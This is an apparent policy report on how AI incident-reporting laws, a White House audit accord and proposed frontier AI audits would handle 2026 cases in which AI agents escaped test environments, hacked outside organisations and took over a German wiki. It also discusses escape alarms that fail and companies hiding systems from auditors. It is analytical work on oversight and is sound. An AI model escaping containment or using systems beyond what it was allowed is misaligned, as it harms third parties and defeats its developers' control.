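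SB 53 did not require a report of the OpenAI breach. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered it below the law's threshold. That conclusion is understandable given the law's wording, because the breach was a cyberattack but caused no known death or injury and nothing close to $1 billion in damage. SB 53 mostly requires a report only after someone is injured. NHTSA's crash rules would probably also capture a valuable warning, such as a car leaving a test track and hitting a parked van without hurting anyone.

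Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*), but now says it should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

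The breach was probably reportable in the EU, and OpenAI told the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) warn in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that similar incidents may not be reportable in future. Soares writes that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about another incident, in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

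OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki for about two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts on it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the incident fits neither of the code's obvious categories, a security breach or serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI later filed an EU report on the incident, but the Commission would not say when. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported it "without undue delay", as required.

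### The Commission's questions

By September, the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers, asking about security, access for independent testers and the monitoring of models after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents about the summer's breaches, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies requests, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *'AI must remain under human direction'*.

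The Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission wants to know more about the breaches and whether they affected any organisation based in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies.

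The AI Office has strong legal powers but modest resources. It can demand access to a model, evaluate it, require the developer to reduce a risk, and order a model off the EU market. Before these powers took effect, the journalist Ana Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Henna Virkkunen said in July, in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, that advanced models must be evaluated before they go on sale in the EU. Developers carry out or arrange that evaluation. The EU's own expanded testing capacity should be operational by 2027.

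Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the strongest tools in the Act, but he told Soares that it is limited because a developer can say it has fixed the problem, or has shut the model down and moved to another. He thinks regulators should clarify what they can require to prevent the next incident, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

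### Does the Act cover a model that is still in testing?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can act on these breaches. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. The models were being tested when they broke out, and some may never have been meant for sale, so on a plain reading the Act does not cover the breaches. Gianmarco Gori, a law researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company puts a product on the market.

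The Commission takes a broader view, and told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk applies from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. There is also a good argument for this reading, since a developer is supposed to have dealt with the risk of losing control by the time it releases a model, and can hardly do so if it ignores that risk during training. Stanciuc reports that the Commission might therefore treat the breaches as failures of risk assessment.

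The Act's research exemption does not cover testing in "real world conditions", a phrase that could help either side. The attacked organisations were real, which could mean the exemption does not apply. But the Act uses the phrase for a planned trial outside the laboratory, and neither developer planned to test its models on these organisations. If a regulator reads the phrase to cover only planned trials, a company that openly tests a product on volunteers has more duties than one whose model escapes by accident.

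Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that unreleased models may still fall under the Act, and notes that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the OpenAI breach. The Act's preamble partly supports this argument. It exempts a model used purely for internal processes only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. On those terms, it would be hard to exempt a model that writes the code for ChatGPT, but much easier to exempt one that researchers use only for experiments.

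A research exemption makes sense because developers need to find out in a controlled setting whether a model can hack, and they would have less reason to look if every surprise led to a fine. That justification is much weaker once a model has damaged somebody else's systems. The Commission could protect legitimate research and still penalise a developer for failing to contain a test that it knew was dangerous. The EU's courts would probably have to decide whether the current text allows this.

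### The case against such laws

Some critics say laws like these burden companies without making anyone safer, and that small firms suffer most because they have fewer lawyers. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the legislature found that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents, but the clause on fines does not mention them. The objection is stronger against the EU AI Act, which sets its computing threshold for models with systemic risk ten times lower and has no revenue threshold for them.

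Protecting small firms also leaves gaps. The California legislature recognised that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future. Company size is an even worse guide to present harms. Character Technologies almost certainly earned far less than $500 million a year, yet the first prominent lawsuits over chatbots and suicide concerned its app.

Another objection is that AI changes too fast for legislation. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute, calls this an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench a bad rule, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report considers SB 53 a reasonable response because it requires companies to produce evidence that later laws can use. This is persuasive for disclosure rules, which do little harm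 if they are imperfect. But the quality of the evidence depends on the reporting threshold, and California's did not cover the Hugging Face breach.

The laws' fixed numerical thresholds are the part most likely to become outdated. A developer may learn to build an equally dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and SB 53 would not cover it. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend updated definitions every year, but it cannot adopt them itself. An earlier version of the bill let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to a later California State Assembly analysis, legislators replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, which gives companies more certainty but makes updates slower.

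The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) makes the opposite complaint about the EU, arguing that the AI Act's constant experimentation makes the rules less stable. For example, when the EU postponed the high-risk rules, companies that had prepared for August 2026 had already spent money, while their slower rivals had not. OpenAI, by contrast, wants European rules to stay "flexible enough to adapt". No law can fully satisfy both demands, but a regulator can keep the duty stable and update only the technical details, such as the test questions.

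Companies also object to following different rules in different places. Suppose an agent escapes from a test, disrupts a hospital's computers and injures a patient. If all three laws applied, the developer would have 72 hours to report to New York, between 2 and 15 days to report to the EU depending on the damage, and 15 days to report to California. It would also have to work through three different definitions while still trying to stop the agent.

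A company can meet all the deadlines by working to the shortest one, so the conflict mostly creates extra paperwork. SB 53 partly addresses this by allowing California to accept compliance with federal reporting rules instead, if the federal government adopts rules that are at least as strict. A common form would help companies and let regulators in different places compare what each developer had told them.

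## The White House accord: voluntary audits and their deadlines

The United States has no federal law like SB 53 or the EU AI Act. Instead, on 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because Trump prefers that name (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Each company promised to have an independent outsider check its safety controls. In December the companies agreed to hire these auditors by the end of the year, but they set no deadline for finishing the audits and no rule about who may carry them out.

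### What the six companies signed

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon and Character Technologies did not sign, nor did any developer based outside the United States.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document, one page of which holds the signatures. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes or closely paraphrases most of the text. Each company is to have four "layers":

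- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and that keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

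This would be a change for some signatories, since most of the safety frameworks in the SaferAI comparison made no provision for internal audit. Other signatories may have little to add. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies already take some of these steps or had promised to. Anthropic, for example, had already committed to an outside audit roughly once a year.

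The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to monitor. Mascellino links the clause on hacking to disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI that their models had already reached beyond test environments. The accord's examples do not include medical advice, conversations about suicide or sexual images of real people. A company could add controls for these, but can comply without them.

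The auditor's task is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but each company decides what its controls are intended to do. In early January, Grok publicly generated images that undressed women because xAI had released an editing tool that allowed it. An auditor who checked only whether xAI's controls worked as designed might have found no fault with them.

### The December deadlines

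The accord contained no dates. A White House task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now oversees it. The task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed on five commitments, which *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports from the White House's statement.

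| Deadline | Commitment | Not specified |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Its size and powers |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the audit covers and when it ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How long the timeline may be |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict they must be, and whether all six companies share them |
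| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | What happens if it does not meet |

According to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet.

The deadlines require a company to hire its auditor a month before it must have the standards that the auditor would check. An auditor hired early can usefully point out gaps in a draft, but if it helps write the standards, it will later be judging its own work. The board committee is also supposed to review compliance by the day the standards are due, when it can confirm that they exist but can hardly know whether they work.

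The December statement also describes a different job for the auditor. Under the accord, the auditor assesses the company's controls, while under the statement, companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". An accounting firm could check whether a developer ran its hacking test before each release, but finding out whether the model can break out of a test environment takes people who know how to attack it. A company could hire either kind of auditor and say it had met the deadline.

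### Two audits of the same alarm

The accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with very different degrees of rigour.

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, each use an alarm that should sound when a model escapes its test environment. Neither company knows that its alarm misses 15% of escapes.

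Alder hires the consultancy that helped design its alarm and gives it two weeks. The consultancy stages three escapes. The chance that the alarm catches all three is 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 61%, so Alder will probably receive a clean report. Birch hires a laboratory it has no other business with, and gives it four months, full access to its logs and the right to publish. The laboratory stages 200 escapes, and the alarm misses about 30 of them.

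Both companies have kept their promise by hiring an external auditor. Anyone who compares the two reports will conclude that Alder is safer, although the two companies' alarms are equally bad. A company that mainly wants good publicity therefore has a reason to buy the weaker audit. If every auditor had to stage the same 200 escapes, most of this advantage would disappear.

Desai, as her article discloses, is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of this kind, so she has a commercial interest in rules that require them. Her suggestion that auditors should be accredited therefore deserves scrutiny, since accreditation could shut out university teams and small testing laboratories that know the models better than an assurance firm does. Readers can check her description of the gap against the accord, so her commercial interest does not weaken it. She also warns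 that audits must not become too expensive for smaller developers.

### Bad findings and who hears of them

If an auditor finds a serious fault, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. The accord sets no deadline for the repair and does not require the company to delay a release or tell a regulator in the meantime. Suppose an auditor reports in January that a model due to launch in February can leave its test environment. The company could launch it on schedule and still say it was working on the repair.

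The directors on the committee may also find it hard to resist management. The accord calls for an independent committee but again doesn't define "independent". At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes and could replace a director who opposed him.

According to the accord, its four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology. Zuckerberg made the same point at the White House, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports. But a company does not have to publish the auditor's name, the scope of the audit or the findings, so a customer choosing between two chatbots may learn only that somebody has audited both developers.

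### The case for a voluntary accord

Supporters of the accord can point to its speed. The first deadlines fall three months after the signing. The EU AI Act became law in August 2024, but the Commission could not enforce the Act's duties on general-purpose models until two years later. Britain's investigation of Grok's images has lasted eleven months without a ruling. The comparison slightly overstates the accord's speed, because hiring an auditor is only the start of an audit, but a law passed this autumn would have been very unlikely to get auditors hired by December.

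Meta, which refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and xAI, which signed only part of it, have agreed in principle to an outside audit under the accord. They may have found the accord easier to accept because its terms are less demanding than the code's and they can stop complying without a fine.

A voluntary agreement is also easier to change. The companies agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models become more capable, whereas California's legislature would have to amend SB 53 to change its computing threshold. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with room for innovation, including in safety. The vice president likewise defends working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and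 industry accord*). The drawback is that the companies will write their own standards.

Some companies hold products back voluntarily. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model because of safety concerns. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said in a television interview that the company must be able to "make very confident safety cases and claims". Outsiders have only OpenAI's account of what it found and what would justify resuming the rollout.

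The accord could also help legislators write a law. According to its text, "it may make sense to codify these steps" eventually. Six audits done in different ways could show legislators which methods find real faults before they write one into a statute. But that would require legislators to see the audits, and nothing in the accord gives them that right.

Critics object to the whole approach. Robin Jia, a computer scientist also at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of placing "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on the internet and society, said that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Pascal's claim is probably too strong, since voluntary restraint has some effect and the binding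 laws in Europe and California miss many of the same harms.

### How companies kept earlier promises

Most of the signatories have promised outside testing before. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records a commitment to internal and external security testing. Nvidia was one of the eight. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had made the same promise two months earlier, together with Microsoft and Amazon.

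*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies that eventually joined the accord on what they had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

These scores measure disclosure as well as conduct. A company that guards its weights well but keeps its methods secret, perhaps for good reason, would score zero. The study also cannot show what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing. But it shows that, two years after the first companies signed, outsiders could not confirm that the companies had kept many of their promises.

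Promises to governments about testing have a similar history. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed to work with governments on testing new models before release. Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024) reported in April that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) access for these tests. By the end of 2024, the institute had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. But the promise set no minimum time for a test, so a developer could keep it by giving the institute only a few days.

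By the end of 2025, most of the companies that had promised safety frameworks at or after the Seoul summit had published them. Several of the frameworks were vague, and some companies later weakened theirs.

Companies have more reliably kept promises that outsiders can easily check, such as publishing a document, than promises to do work whose quality only insiders can judge. If that continues, most or all of the six will probably have hired an auditor by 31 December. That record gives much less reason to expect all six audits to be thorough.

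### The Senate and the Federal Trade Commission

On the day of the signing, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made safety reviews mandatory. A statute can bind companies that would never volunteer, and courts can penalise those that break it. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump said the companies are "morally binding" themselves to police their own conduct. Earlier that day, Trump had promised not to limit the development of AI or support calls for "guardrails", so the accord is unlikely to be written into law soon, even if its text allows for that.

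The government also has a voluntary process for reviewing frontier systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a group of policy advocates on 9 September, asked Trump to publish the framework for this process. The letter objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to new systems. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a cyberattack could help an attacker. That concern hardly applies to the rules of the review, such as which models it covers and what counts as a failure.

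The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), by contrast, can compel companies to hand over evidence. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reports that the agency is investigating both companies for possible consumer-protection violations. It began the inquiry in the summer and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) reports that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and made similar demands of people at other AI companies. Anthropic has said the inquiry could be costly and could force changes to how it designs its models.

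An auditor under the accord sees only what its client agrees to show, so the FTC may learn more about these incidents than any auditor will. But the FTC is investigating particular companies after the incidents, not running a common test on their models. Its investigations may end without public findings, and a subpoena is not evidence that a company broke the law.

The inquiry could nevertheless make the accord somewhat less voluntary. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and it has long treated a company's broken public promises about privacy or security as deception. If a company falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models, the agency could have a case. It would be much harder for the agency to prove that a company's internal controls were not "robust", the accord's term, because the accord does not define it.

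## Proposals for independent audits of AI developers

The White House accord commits six companies to hiring an outside auditor but does not define the auditor's job. Eight months before the signing, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had described what auditors should examine, how much access they need and who should check them.

Fortune (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded AVERI, a non-profit institute, to press for outside audits of AI companies. AVERI has raised $7.5 million, partly from people who work at such companies, according to The Decoder. Several of Brundage's nearly 50 co-authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems and would gain business if audits became normal.

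### What the auditor would examine

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks or sexual images of real people who have not consented
- unintended behaviour, such as false medical information or an AI agent that deletes important files
- failures of information security, such as the theft of a model or of users' data
- "emergent social phenomena", meaning harms that develop as people use a system, such as emotional dependence or the facilitation of self-harm.

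This list is wider than both the accord's examples and SB 53, which leaves out the social harms entirely, according to Brundage and colleagues' own comparison. They checked the list against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database. It covered all of them except incidents that involved other technology, such as Waymo's cars, or did little harm. This suggests auditors would examine the right kinds of risk, but it does not show that they would find the faults.

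For each risk, the auditor would check whether the company's claims are true and compare its practices with the law and the best practice in the industry. Without that comparison, a company could pass by promising very little.

An audit of one model can be accurate and still mislead, because a developer runs many models and products. A clean audit of ChatGPT Health's dedicated space, for example, would not have covered the ordinary chats where its early users asked most of their health questions. Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. A model that refuses to write a virus may still write one in harmless-looking pieces if the user splits the work across several accounts. Strong safeguards on a public website also do little if a thief can copy the model from a poorly guarded server and run it without them.

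The auditor would examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Records of computing power can reveal a large model that the company did not disclose, and interviews can show whether staff follow the written rules for releasing models.

### Access, and findings that expire

Auditors would need much more access than outside evaluators usually get today. They would test models with safeguards off, read internal risk assessments and interview staff. If a company refused access without a good reason, auditors would count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

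Brundage and colleagues propose borrowing a practice from company mergers for AI audits, in which small teams of outsiders study the companies' secrets under strict rules. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them can train its model to answer them.

In August 2026, AVERI tried a testing method that protects both the developer's model and the auditor's questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes the test, which ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents even from the computer's owner. AVERI and Google first approved the code that would run in the enclave. The model and the questions then went in encrypted, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The questions came from an unused part of the AILuminate benchmark.

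Even a sound audit finding can go out of date within days, because a developer can change how a product behaves without changing the model, for example by loosening a filter or connecting the product to a search engine. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to every finding, such as the model version and the safety settings, and the finding would lapse if any of them changed significantly. The auditor would review management once or twice a year, examine new releases as they came out, and monitor the product's behaviour continuously with automated checks. Under this proposal, a January 2026 finding about ChatGPT Health would have lapsed by July at the latest, when OpenAI brought connected health records into ordinary conversations.

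There is no agreement yet on how large a change to an AI system should invalidate an audit finding. Auditors would never finish if every small update invalidated their findings, but if only a new model did so, a company could remove a safeguard from an existing model and keep its certificate.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) rate the audit, not the company, so an AAL-3 audit could show with high confidence that a developer's safeguards are bad.

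| Level | Length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system and some internal documents about it | Most of what the company says about itself | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's inner workings, test logs, decision records, staff from several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | By mid-2026, with investment |
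| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, their training data and internal messages about safety | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Early 2027 at best |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, with surprise inspections and physical tests of hardware | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Late 2027 at best |

Suppose a developer claims that its image tool refuses 99% of requests to undress a real person, and that nobody can use a version without this safeguard. In an AAL-1 audit, the auditor could measure the refusal rate by sending its own requests, but would have to take the company's word that no unprotected version was in use.

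An AAL-2 auditor could also repeat the company's own test, confirm that customers get the version that passed it, and ask staff whether anyone had made exceptions. These checks would probably expose carelessness, but not an unprotected version that the company was deliberately hiding. An AAL-3 auditor could inspect any system and account for the company's computing power, so hiding a large system would be difficult. An AAL-4 auditor would assume that the company was trying to cheat and would check its chips for tampering. Brundage and colleagues envision that level for treaties between rival countries.

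AAL-1 matches the best current practice. Brundage and colleagues see one of the first examples in a review by METR, a non-profit testing organisation, of Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. They recommend that all frontier developers meet at least AAL-1 and that the leading ones reach AAL-2 soon.

They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, but stress that these are loose guesses. SB 53's main duties begin at $500 million in yearly revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that. A small company with a companion app would be much less able to afford an audit.

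AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, mainly because the auditor would have to know that nothing was missing from the evidence. An employee can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and one changed setting can switch off a safeguard. Cryptographers are working on ways for a company to prove facts about its models without revealing the models themselves, but these methods need too much computing power to be practical at scale. AVERI's enclave test helps with secrecy, but it cannot detect a model that the developer never puts into the enclave.

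### Who would check the auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for AI. It would set standards subject to government approval, have some audits repeated to see whether a second auditor reached the same conclusion, and withdraw accreditation from auditors who did bad work. They prefer a private body partly because it could pay enough to recruit people AI companies also want to hire.

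They would also let several governments appoint its board, so that no single government could control it. That precaution looks sensible because officials at the US government's AI safety centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that published standards may do harm if nobody has the job of updating them. Competing standards multiply and soon go out of date. Manheim and colleagues point out that ChatGPT changed its underlying model and gained the ability to handle images in less than a year. Their warning applies strongly to test questions and much less to rules about an auditor's independence, which hardly need to change when a new model comes out.

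Brundage and colleagues propose three more measures. Legal protection, often called a safe harbour, would shield people who test systems in good faith from lawsuits and account bans if they followed agreed rules. It would also help auditors, who might otherwise avoid the riskiest companies for fear that a client would sue over a bad finding. Governments could require audits of the AI they buy, especially for health and defence, and could require insurers to clarify whether their policies cover harm from AI.

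| Measure | What already exists |
|---|---|
| Accreditation of auditors | Accredited firms audit companies for AIUC-1, a private certificate for AI agents |
| Body that oversees auditors | Only a proposal in January 2026, though the AI Evaluator Forum, which eight testing and research organisations founded in December 2025, has a voluntary standard on access and conflicts of interest |
| Legal protection for testers | A British proposal from November 2025 for authorised testing with child abuse images |
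| Audits as a condition of government purchases | A recommendation in January 2026 |
| Insurance tied to testing | At least one policy, for a maker of AI voice agents |

Careful auditors have their own reason to want common rules. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), an auditor argues that a credible market would protect them from being undercut by auditors who don't do the work properly.

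A standard can also influence the courts before any legislature adopts it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Going without one was common, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a developer that skipped a cheap and well-known audit might find it harder to claim it had taken reasonable care.

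### Insurance and the AIUC-1 certificate

Insurance could give developers a financial reason to accept audits. Suppose two chatbot companies each want cover against a claim of $100 million. The careful company has a 1% chance of such a claim in a year, and the careless one has a 3% chance. An insurer that could not tell them apart would charge each $2 million, before adding its own costs. The careful company would pay twice its expected loss and might go without insurance, leaving the insurer with only the riskier customer. An audit that showed which company was careful would cut that company's premium to $1 million, so it would save money even if the audit cost $500,000.

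These figures are invented, and the saving is possible only if audit results predict claims. Insurers have little experience of claims against AI companies, which makes this hard to check.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched in July 2025, already combines a standard with insurance. In Fortune (2025), the company argues that the two "go hand-in-hand" because insurers can insist on precautions. Its certificate, AIUC-1, covers AI agents that businesses use. According to LRQA, an assurance firm, certified companies undergo an audit of their policies and controls and thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, is adding certified companies to its public registry. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that the certificate enabled ElevenLabs, which makes AI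 voice agents, to insure them.

The certificate is narrower than the audit Brundage and colleagues propose. It covers a company's agents, which may run on another developer's model. Brundage and colleagues think such an audit is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model.

AIUC also has a conflict of interest. Schellman, the assurance firm that Desai runs, describes AIUC's business as certification, auditing and insurance, so AIUC earns money when companies pass its own test. Its founders reply that it would lose money if the agents it certified caused expensive harm. That gives AIUC a real incentive to prevent harm, but only harm that leads to a claim. If a voice agent gave a caller bad advice and she never complained, the insurer would lose nothing. Two people who work for AIUC co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which makes a case for insurance.

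### Testing by age and vulnerability

Brundage and colleagues leave auditors to choose most of their own tests. Williams and Scurrell want outside testers to organise their work around the age and vulnerability of a system's users. They give three reasons why developers' own tests fall short.

The first is commercial pressure. A company that wants to launch a product has a reason to design tests that confirm it is ready. Brundage and colleagues describe a well-documented example from aviation, the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two crashes that killed 346 people. The American regulator had let Boeing itself certify 96% of the aircraft's parts. In a survey of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator, 39% reported undue pressure and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns.

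Developers' testers are mostly adults with technical jobs. They may recognise manipulation in a reply that a child would find friendly or someone with dementia would find confusing. Most testing happens before release, but some harms build up over months of use. Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release.

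Internal tests are still useful, since developers know their systems best and can test them at any time. But the limits of these tests explain why developers shouldn't make the final judgment on whether their systems are safe.

Williams and Scurrell name five factors that affect how easily a system's behaviour turns into injury:

- whether the user understands what the system is and how far to trust it
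- whether the user can stop using it
- whether the user is still learning a skill that the system takes over
- how much power the user has to act on a wrong answer
- whether the system is likely to replace human company.

They then list the factors that they consider raised at each stage of life.

| Age | Raised factors |
|---|---|
| 0–7 | Understanding, learning |
| 8–12 | Understanding, learning, replacing people |
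| 13–17 | Ability to stop, learning, replacing people |
| 18–25 | Learning, power to act |
| 26–64 | Power to act |
| 65 and over | Understanding, ability to stop, power to act, replacing people |

People over 65 have the most raised factors, yet Williams and Scurrell find that existing rules on age-appropriate design apply almost entirely to children.

Testing would have three tiers. In the first, software would simulate thousands of users, such as an older man who trusts the chatbot too much and controls his own savings. Experts would then investigate the suspicious results, with child psychologists reviewing the teenage cases and specialists in ageing the older ones. The third tier would monitor real use after release and compare people with others of their own age, because longer sessions might be harmless among adults but a sign of dependence among teenagers.

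### How the coverage measure works

Williams and Scurrell propose to measure how much of this work a developer has done. Each combination of an age group and a factor is one cell in a grid. Their measure, coverage, is the share of cells that have a test, a baseline (the normal result) and a threshold at which somebody must be alerted.

Here is an invented grid with two age groups and three factors for each:

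| Cell | Test | Baseline | Threshold | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers, understanding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Teenagers, ability to stop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Teenagers, replacing people | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Over-65s, understanding | Yes | No | No | No |
| Over-65s, ability to stop | No | No | No | No |
| Over-65s, power to act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Three of the six cells are covered, so coverage is 50%. If only raised factors count, the developer has covered two cells out of five, or 40%, because understanding is not a raised factor for teenagers. Williams and Scurrell do not specify which calculation they intend. Their full grid has 30 cells, or 15 if only raised factors count, so a regulator would have to choose one calculation before comparing companies.

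The measure shows only whether tests exist, so a chatbot could fail every test and still have 100% coverage. The developer in the example could also raise its coverage from 50% to 67% by adding a threshold for teenagers who replace their friends with the chatbot, and setting it so high, at 12 hours of use a day, that it would rarely be reached.

Nobody has validated the scheme. Williams and Scurrell describe the five factors as hypotheses and say that researchers still need to find out whether each tier catches different failures and whether outside testing finds more than developers find on their own. The claim that AI harms people who are still learning a skill is based on studies of adults who had already learned it.

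The ChatGPT lawsuits also fit the grid poorly. Most of the people whose deaths led to the suits were adults, and their families blame psychological dependence, but the grid does not list difficulty in stopping or the replacement of human company as raised risks for people aged 18 to 64. Williams and Scurrell say the other factors are present at every age, but testers who concentrated on the raised ones could still miss the danger described in these suits.

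### When the company pays its auditor

An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen was partly checking arrangements it had helped to design, and it risked losing both fees if it fell out with Enron. After the scandal, the United States restricted the consulting that auditors may do for their clients and created a board to oversee auditors. According to Brundage and colleagues, the board's inspectors have since repeatedly criticised auditors for ticking boxes and paying too little attention to detail.

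Product certification has a better record, although manufacturers pay for it too. UL, an American testing organisation, certifies products against safety standards, and its mark appears on 22 billion products a year. UL has so many clients that it can afford to lose one by failing its product. Shops and insurers may also refuse products without a mark they trust, and regulators can order recalls.

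An AI auditor would find it harder than a financial auditor to stay independent of its clients because there are so few frontier developers. Financial auditors generally treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. An AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit, at least at first.

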